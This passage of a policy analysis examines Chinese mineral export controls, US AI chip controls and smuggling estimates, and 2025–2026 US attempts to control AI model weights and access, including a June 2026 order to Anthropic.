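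Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended its October measures for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same period and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. Mariani, in *Export Controls Beyond Security*, attributes the pause in the Affiliates Rule to pressure over rare earths. That pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the truce also covered soybeans, shipping fees and fentanyl. Still, China got a specific American export control suspended, which is more than it got from Japan in 2010.

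AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) report that in November 2026 China extended its suspensions of export controls for a short period. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April licensing rules never lapsed, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a ban on sales to the American military never lapsed either.

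| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets (April 2025) | In force for all countries |
| Licences for five more rare earths and for foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027, though exporters still need licences |
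| Ban on goods with military uses for American military users | In force |

The licences remain useful to China in other negotiations. In October 2026 a ministry spokesman offered to keep helping European buyers get rare earth licences and said he hoped Europe would help with licences for Chinese companies in return (Global Times, *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*, 2026).

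### Nexperia's chips

The Affiliates Rule also helped cause a shortage of very simple chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and basic logic chips. Most cost a few cents, and a car can contain hundreds of them. Wingtech was on the Entity List, so the new rule would have covered Nexperia too.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared the company's management would move technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive, who was also Wingtech's founder. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The company made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but sent about 70 percent of its output to China, mainly to one factory in Dongguan, where the wafers were cut into chips and packaged.

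Other companies, such as Infineon and Onsemi, sell similar parts, and Nexperia reportedly had only about 40 percent of the market for some of the types that cars use. But before a carmaker can use another company's transistor, the supplier has to test it through heat, cold and vibration and show that the brake or steering unit around it still works. The European carmakers' association said in October that approving new suppliers and expanding their production would take several months, while stocks would last a few weeks.

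Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and cut production in the United States and Canada. It later estimated the cost of the shortage at 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion. The German parts makers Bosch and ZF cut working hours at some plants, including ZF's in Schweinfurt. After the Trump–Xi truce China began exempting chips for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. By then the Dutch parent had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, so each half of the company was withholding supplies the other needed. The dispute over who controls the company continued into 2026.

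The US test of foreign availability would have given little warning of this. The substitutes were of comparable quality and came from unrestricted suppliers, who could probably have made enough within a year or so. The test doesn't cover how long customers need to approve a substitute. The American drone maker Skydio had a similar problem after China sanctioned it. Its only battery supplier was a Chinese subsidiary of Japan's TDK, and Skydio rationed batteries because it expected to need up to six months to qualify another supplier.

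| Good | Share of the supplier that stopped | First known stoppages | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium for the United States | 99 percent of raw metal | None known | Months, while China still sold to other countries |
| Heat-resistant magnets | About 90 percent of rare earth refining | Within two months | Years |
| Yttrium for coatings | About 99 percent of capacity to separate heavy rare earths | Ten months | About three years, on suppliers' plans |
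| Nexperia's chips | About 40 percent of some types for cars | 24 days | Several months |

In these cases, a supplier's market share was a poor guide to how quickly factories stopped. Carmakers held few spare transistors because more were normally easy to buy, while companies that used yttrium had enough to last most of a year. Market share mattered more for how long the shortage could last.

### Separation, magnets and the ban on know-how

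Rare earths are hard to separate because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Refiners mix a solution of them with an oily solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour, and repeat this many times. If each step improves the ratio between two elements by a factor of 1.5, it takes 17 steps to get from an even mixture to about 985 parts to one (1.5¹⁷). A plant has to do this for several pairs of elements and recover nearly all of each, so it needs hundreds of linked tanks, and a mistake in one can upset the rest for weeks.

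Magnet makers then need the oxide turned into metal. They melt the metal into an alloy, grind the alloy into a fine powder that can catch fire in air, line up the grains in a magnetic field and bake them. A country that opens a mine without these later stages will probably send its ore to China, as Myanmar does.

China has long banned exports of its technology for separating rare earths, and in December 2023 it also banned exports of magnet-making technology. These bans are separate from the suspended October measures. They follow the reasoning of the Bucy report, which recommended protecting manufacturing know-how before anyone could pass it on. Wübbeke and Catarata describe similar restrictions in other industries. For example, Chinese officials reportedly held back equipment and engineers that Apple's supplier Foxconn needed for iPhone factories in India.

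The ban slows competitors more than it shuts them out. The French company Solvay knows how to separate rare earths, and Japanese companies make excellent magnets. Takshashila distinguishes dominance based on low prices, which other countries can overcome if prices stay high, from dominance based on a large gap in capability, as in advanced lithography. Rare earth processing seems to fall between the two, because competitors understand the chemistry but few have recent experience running a large plant.

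### Japan's shortage in 2026

Japan is having the worst trouble with China's mineral controls, even though it has had the longest time to prepare. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, and China has since withheld many minerals from Japan. Japan imported 13 tons of dysprosium raw materials in the first half of 2026, 82 percent less than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026).

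Yttrium oxide protects the insides of chipmaking machines and the blades of jet engines. In *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, Wang Runlian (2026) reports that China's exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tons in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tons in the same months of 2026. Japan's total imports of the oxide fell by about 70 percent, to 294 tons. These figures suggest that other suppliers roughly tripled their sales to Japan but replaced only about a fifth of the lost Chinese supply.

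In September Japanese importers paid 64 times as much per kilogram as a year earlier. If use had fallen as far as imports, σ would be about 0.29. But companies were using up stocks, so use probably fell less than imports, and σ may be well below 0.29. The chipmaker Kioxia and the engine parts maker IHI said in the autumn that their production had not suffered. But Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026), in *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*, found signs in company filings that mineral shortages were beginning to affect the wider economy.

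Japan had financed the Australian company Lynas since 2011 to avoid this. For most of that time, Lynas mainly supplied light rare earths such as neodymium. Japan received its first shipment of the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium from Lynas's Malaysian plant only in October 2025. A country can therefore reduce its dependence on China for rare earths as a group and remain just as dependent on it for the few that would be hardest to replace. Clayton and colleagues' advice to find alternatives for a few true chokepoints still looks sound, but countries need to apply it to each element separately.

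### New supply, by what it has produced

Most plans for replacing Chinese yttrium have yet to be carried out. Lynas's Japanese partner Sojitz expects the Malaysian plant to increase its supply in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, while Lynas gives 2028 as the date for yttrium. Solvay signed a contract in November 2026 for Brazilian material containing yttrium, with shipments due to begin in 2028. USA Rare Earth is further along. Its demonstration plant in Colorado delivered its first batch of yttrium oxide to a customer in November, and its Brazilian mine began commercial shipments.

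Money alone has been slow to help. Yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America that month and about $9 in China, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). A bank won't lend against a price that could collapse as soon as China issues more licences, and much the same risk ruined Molycorp in 2015. The US government has therefore guaranteed MP Materials, which now runs the Mountain Pass mine, at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. If the market price is $90, the government pays the other $20. MP received $8.1 million this way in the third quarter of 2026. The guarantee protects an existing mine and doesn't cover the heavy rare earths that Japan is short of.

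Magnet production is further behind. *America Needs 48,000 Tons of Rare Earth Magnets. It Only Makes 300*, an article on the investors' website Baystreet.ca, puts annual American production of the most common type at well under 1 percent of the country's needs. In Europe, the German company Heraeus was running its magnet recycling plant at 1 percent of capacity in mid-2025, during the shortage, and said the plant would have to close unless sales improved.

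The United States relied on imports for more than half its supply of each of 54 minerals in 2025, up from 46 minerals the year before, according to *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold*. Gleason (2026), in *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi*, expects the country to depend on Chinese rare earths well into the 2030s, despite rapid building.

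Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. The US government has awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste. Buying and storing enough gallium for two years of reported American consumption would have cost about $19 million at 2024 import prices, but it would cost much more now. Wang Runlian cites a Bloomberg report from November 2026 that gallium cost twelve times as much outside China as inside it.

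## What the chip controls have done, 2022 to December 2026

China has had more ways to replace American AI chips than Japan has had to replace Chinese yttrium. Chinese companies could draw on stockpiles, buy weaker chips that were still legal, smuggle in the best ones, rent machines abroad, use Chinese chips, or build models that need less computing. Researchers mostly measure compute, the processing power available for AI, in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the top speed of Nvidia's H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15, even though it runs some models as fast as an H100.

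ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total at about 2.7 million H100 equivalents by adding up chip shipments, smuggling, Chinese production and rented Western machines. The next day ChinaTalk published a second estimate of 2.8 million, based on how much computing Chinese AI companies would need for what they do. The two authors had not shared their numbers, but the second estimate relied on a lot of guesswork, so the close match may be partly luck. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang wrote in November 2026 that the United States had roughly seven times as much compute as China.

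### Stockpiles and weaker chips

Chinese companies bought large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted its export in December 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that they stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei had also built up a stock of processors. Engineers who took apart its leading chip of 2025 found a processor made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

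The weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China were a larger source at first. In 2024 Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips there, five times as many as Huawei made, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. That is roughly 1.5 million chips, equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s.

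The April restriction required a licence for every H20 sale. Nvidia sold none in China the next quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The Trump administration reversed itself in July and later agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. But China's government discouraged companies from buying H20s and questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws, so sales did not recover.

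In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, this time for a 25 percent share. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. Officials would judge applications case by case instead of refusing them by default, if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second.

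CFR warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales on that scale would also have needed Chinese approval, and Tom's Hardware reported that China's government was pressing companies to meet up to 80 percent of their needs from domestic suppliers. According to the same article, which put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero in its headline, Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026.

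### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. The first started with every publicly alleged case from 2024 and 2025, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI discounted this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. If investigators find a quarter of all smuggled chips, for instance, the true total is four times what they found. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100 equivalents.

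The other method estimated sales on the Chinese black market. Journalists had found dozens of vendors, so Epoch AI multiplied a range of vendor numbers by a range of yearly sales per vendor, then added an allowance for buyers who didn't use one. This gave a median of 700,000. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China.

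The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI based its central guess of 25 percent partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling. The two methods also rely on some of the same news reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

A few big schemes make up most of the known total. FDD (2026) describes how American prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to China. According to the indictment, a front company ordered the servers and brokers sent most of them on to China. Knowing the first buyer well is of little use to an AI chip maker if that buyer is lying.

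Customs records can show signs of evasion even when no one is caught. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), found a much larger gap for Taiwan. China's figure for servers from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for servers sent to China. Much of the gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent. A server that went from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears only in the Chinese figure. The gap is therefore evidence of indirect shipping but not of crime, since ordinary servers are legal.

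The prices are stronger evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average in 2026, and only AI servers cost that much. Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade was worth $11 billion or more that year. At $400,000 per server and eight chips per server, that would be about 220,000 chips, not far from Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 for 2025. Licensed H200s could account for some of them.

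Nanos and colleagues also say their data, much of it private, show that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. That is within Epoch AI's range, though it covers a longer period and newer chips do more work per watt.

### Rented machines and the Megaspeed case

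A Chinese company can also leave the chips abroad and use them over the internet. Until November 2026 this was generally legal, as long as the data centre's owner was not Chinese and the customer was not on a sanctions list.

Nobody publishes a count of the chips Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the 20 million H100 equivalents that American companies sold between 2022 and 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out machines leaves 16 million, and also removing what American AI labs have reserved leaves about 9 million. Chinese companies compete with everyone else for those, so the number they rent must be far lower than 9 million. ChinaTalk's total of 2.7 million includes rented machines, while Epoch AI's smuggling study implies a total of about 1.9 million without them. The difference suggests that Chinese companies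 rented roughly 800,000, but this is only a rough guess because the two studies also disagree about smuggling.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company founded in 2023, became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia and rented much of it to Chinese customers. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, puts Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion and says the company's complicated ownership may lead back to China. The imports contained at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 when it inspected Megaspeed's data centres. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in warehouses or on their way to a data centre. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

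*Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note from 2 December 2026, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. In November, leaks about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive turned the case into a scandal, and Huang left the company for a few weeks. On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian organisations on the Entity List.

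### The rule of November 2026

In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to ship AI chips to a Chinese company's branches in other countries. That did nothing about a Malaysian company that bought the chips itself and rented them to a Chinese one. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, covers that case. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS. It makes three main changes:

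- **Rented compute.** Anyone shipping advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already had them must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.
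- **Five more countries.** Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because of the risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
- **Foreign chip factories.** A factory making an advanced processor for a designer the United States has not approved must already presume that it is a restricted AI chip. The rule leaves Chinese designers fewer ways to prove otherwise. In 2024 a processor that TSMC had made for another Chinese company, Sophgo, turned up in a Huawei AI chip.

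Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold for significant compute as a combined TPP of 12 million, which takes 758 H100s to exceed. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one. Two centres that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies are below the threshold separately, at about 6.3 million each, but above it if linked.

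The threshold restricts training more than everyday use. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres and run a finished model on them, because each user's request can go to a different centre. Training one large model across them would be much harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, as in the workstation clusters of the 1990s.

Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, within weeks of the rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, banks paused loans for data centres, and some owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. How much compute Chinese companies lose will depend on the licences, which officials will consider case by case. Chinese companies can still rent machines in data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the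 country are not exported.

### Huawei's chips and Chinese memory

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based this figure on estimates of how much memory Huawei could get from each source.

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory used instead of HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Old stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
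| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

A third of these chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and half use a substitute. Huawei designed the version with slower memory for reading users' prompts, a job limited more by processing speed than by memory.

The 1.5 million chips amount to about 880,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 2026 output. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the H100's processing speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware places it between the H100 and the H200, but Huawei's headline figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, which neither of those Nvidia chips supports.

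Huawei is currently limited by a shortage of memory, not processors. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

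Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output of computing power in 2026 would be about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte. By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in memory should shrink to 11 times, but its advantage in computing per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, leaving Huawei with about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory speed, which matters more for running models, Huawei would reach about 3 percent.

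The growing advantage in computing per gigabyte comes largely from lithography. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its latest chips. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20 percent more. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. To compensate, Huawei plans to put more silicon into each chip and connect thousands of chips at a time.

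Larger systems make up for some of the difference, but they use more electricity and require more engineering work. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calculates that it might take 300,000 of Huawei's 2025 chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Cottier's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) finds that a big Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the Inner Mongolia centre's capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, based partly on satellite pictures of its cooling equipment.

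These forecasts cover only Huawei, but Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese companies also design AI chips. The forecasts could also be too low if CXMT improves faster than expected. Epoch AI tried a very optimistic case in which Chinese HBM production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should be making in 2028.

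Chinese companies have paid smugglers well above the normal price for Nvidia chips, which is hard to reconcile with a Huawei executive's claim in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. Software is one reason they pay this premium. When DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete the training and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

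### Models that need less computing

DeepSeek is also the best-known example of a developer getting more from limited hardware. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, chips with slower connections that could legally be exported to China until October 2023. Its engineers wrote software to work around the slow connections. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that scarcity has pushed Chinese developers towards efficient models. But CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* traces DeepSeek's skill to its parent, a hedge fund whose traders competed on speed and often ran their own data centres, so the engineers may have learned to use computing power efficiently before the controls began.

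Wang puts the American lead in AI models at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. A sevenfold lead in compute could amount to only about a year. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given model to a third each year, and that China's compute doubles each year. Each year China can then train a model six times as demanding, measured by the compute it would need with today's methods, so it makes up a factor of seven in ln 7 / ln 6, or about 1.1 years.

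The actual lead is shorter than this, perhaps because Chinese companies learn from published research and train on the outputs of American models. American labs also use much of their compute to serve customers. RAND points out that total compute matters even if China's best model is nearly as good as the best American one, because it determines how many copies of the model a country can run at once.

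### Rhodium's four outcomes

Rhodium Group compares two policies. Under the transactional policy, the United States stops smuggling but lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, it also stops the renting and cancels the H200 licences. Strict enforcement would double the American lead in compute in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. If American compute is the same under both policies, then without strict enforcement about half of the compute available to Chinese companies in 2027 would come from smuggling, renting and H200s.

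By 2030 the result depends just as much on whether Chinese factories succeed.

| American lead in 2030 | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict policy | 17 times | 5 times |

With American compute in 2030 set at 100 units in every case, Chinese companies have about 6 units under the strict policy if production grows slowly and 20 if it grows fast. Under the transactional policy, they have 20 and 33. Access to American compute therefore adds 13 or 14 units, and faster Chinese production adds about as much. Losing that access matters much more to Chinese companies if they have 6 units of their own than if they have 20.

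Strict policy with fast growth in Chinese production leads to the same result as transactional policy with slow growth. If strict controls caused the fast growth, the United States would have gained nothing from them by 2030, though its lead would have been larger in the years before. Policy and production vary independently in the table, so it doesn't show whether strict controls speed up Chinese production. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, partly because the United States fears retaliation of the kind that led to the rare earth truce.

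### What American suppliers lost

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, looked at American companies whose Chinese customers had been hit by export controls. They matched US government lists of restricted Chinese companies with records of who supplied whom, then measured the suppliers' abnormal returns around each announcement. An abnormal return is the change in a share price beyond what movements in the wider market would predict. If the market rises 1 percent and a company that normally moves with it falls 1.5 percent, its abnormal return is −2.5 percent.

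On average, suppliers lost about 2.5 percent of their market value, or $857 million each, for a total of $130 billion. They cut ties with Chinese customers, including some not on any list, and the economists found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with new ones in the United States or in friendly countries. The suppliers' revenue and employment also fell.

These losses don't show that the controls hurt China. The American company's shares would have fallen just as far if its Chinese customer had found another supplier the next day. The study also mostly covers controls imposed on named companies before the AI boom. Nvidia has since been able to sell nearly every advanced chip it could get made, so the chips it couldn't sell to China mostly had other buyers.

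### Time gained or leverage lost

The argument over the controls is partly about how AI will develop. The AI company Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of building their successors. If so, whoever has the most compute at that point could pull far ahead within months, and selling chips to China now would give up that advantage. Anthropic adds that the United States can risk slowing its own development for the sake of safety only if China slows too.

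Huang and others who oppose stricter controls expect AI to keep improving at a more ordinary pace, so they think a lead of a few months would matter little. They argue that cutting off Chinese customers guarantees sales to Huawei, while continued sales would keep Chinese programmers dependent on Nvidia's software. This is Hirschman's influence effect, since the United States could still threaten a cut-off later, when it might matter more.

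Doubling the lead from 6 times to 12 would gain the United States less than five months, on the assumptions used above for the sevenfold lead. Those months would be valuable only if they came at a decisive moment, and nobody can yet show that they would. The smuggling figures also suggest that past controls gained less time than their designers intended, and China's firms learn faster than the Soviet factories that Lind and Mastanduno describe.

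Selling chips to China gives the United States leverage only if China buys them, and China's government discouraged purchases of the H20 and then the H200 when the United States was willing to sell both. Renting out chips through the cloud also gives the United States more leverage than selling them, because an American cloud company can end a rental at once, while a chip already in China keeps working whatever the United States does.

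Any assessment of the controls depends heavily on whether they sped up China's effort to build its own chip industry or only gave it a new justification. Much of that effort began before the controls. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in key components and materials by 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, and SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips when the October 2022 rule appeared. A third round of the national fund, in 2024, was about as large as the first two together. It may have been a response to the controls, but it also came five years after the second round, the same interval as between the first two.

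A comparison with products the United States didn't restrict would be more informative. Suppose that after 2022, Chinese companies' share of their home market rose from 10 to 40 percent for restricted types of chipmaking equipment, and from 10 to 30 percent for unrestricted types that had received similar state support. The controls might then explain 10 of the 30 percentage points gained in restricted equipment. Even that estimate could be too high if the government had moved engineers from the unrestricted products to the restricted ones.

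Factory records would help too. If SMIC began testing a Chinese etching machine in 2021, the later controls can't have prompted the test, though they may have turned a trial into a large order. For AI companies, the equivalent record is their purchases when they had a choice. Epoch AI finds that Chinese labs still turn to Nvidia chips when they can get them, which suggests that restrictions, American or Chinese, drive them to Huawei. The remaining uncertainty is whether China's government would have discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 if the United States had never imposed any restrictions. Only internal Chinese documents, like the Farewell papers of the Cold War, are likely to resolve it.

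## Controlling AI models and know-how, which can be copied

A smuggler has to bring in another AI chip for each new customer but needs only one copy of an AI model, because the model is a file that can be copied again without affecting the original. The file holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Two trillion weights stored at one byte each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive or can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours.

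Because models can be copied, a leak is much more serious for models than for chips. Smugglers who get 5 percent of the chips can supply only those chips. Suppose instead that five companies own equally good models, and that each has an independent 5 percent chance per year of losing its weights to a thief. The chance that all five are still safe after two years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that a thief has a copy and can supply anyone, much as encryption software spread in the 1990s.

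A high coalition share also gives less protection when the controlled item is an AI model rather than a physical good. A developer outside the coalition can serve the whole world the same day it publishes a comparable model, while an outside supplier of grain or magnets needs ports or factories before it can replace the missing goods.

But running a model still takes hardware. Just holding those two trillion weights in memory would take 25 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100s, and serving many users would take far more. Controls on chips can therefore limit how much a country uses a model it already has. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after a model is published, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

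### Hosted and published models

American AI labs have traditionally kept their weights private. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes how they run the models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Having few suppliers still gives leverage under this arrangement, because the customer never holds the weights and the company can close an account at once, just as a cloud company that rents out chips can. The company can also see what the customer asks, which Farrell and Newman would call a panopticon effect.

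Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that developers can't recall such a model once they release it, and that users can get around its safeguards, for example by training it a little further. Open-weight models also weaken the leverage of companies that don't release their models, because a threat to cut off a better model has little force when a free one does the job well enough.

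Governments may also have limited legal power to stop publication. Vagle considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, a question also raised about encryption code. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### The 2025 rule on weights

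The US first controlled exports of model weights in January 2025, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Alongside new limits on chips, it required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced closed models anywhere in the world. The requirement applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed.

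The rule exempted published weights, and also closed models less powerful than the best open ones. This resembled a foreign availability test, since there is little point in controlling a model when anyone can download a better one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption for leaving most open-source AI development outside the controls. Removing it would have caused a different problem, because an American ban on publishing weights would not have bound Chinese developers.

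In May 2025, shortly before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government stopped enforcing the rule, so there is no evidence of how well a licence requirement for weights would have worked.

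### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

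Officials were worried about hacking. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that another American company had warned that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses in its safeguards were minor and common to other models.

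Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which requires a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service. The department had often used such letters for chip sales to China, but it had never applied one to the use of an AI model. Mayer Brown identifies several legal difficulties:

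- To count as technology under export law, the models had to be necessary for some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one.
- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had treated the remote use of software as something other than an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access.
- The rules on military intelligence name specific countries, but the order applied to every foreigner in the world.

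Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern. The bureau's later rule on rented compute avoided part of the legal problem by licensing the shipment of chips instead of the customer's use of them.

The department began to relax the order on 26 June by letting approved American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government, according to DW. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

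The order shows that a government can stop the use of hosted models worldwide with one letter. The control was imprecise, because American customers lost access too. It kept a dangerous capability from people only if other models available to them lacked it, and Commerce published no comparison at the time.

### Licensing by request

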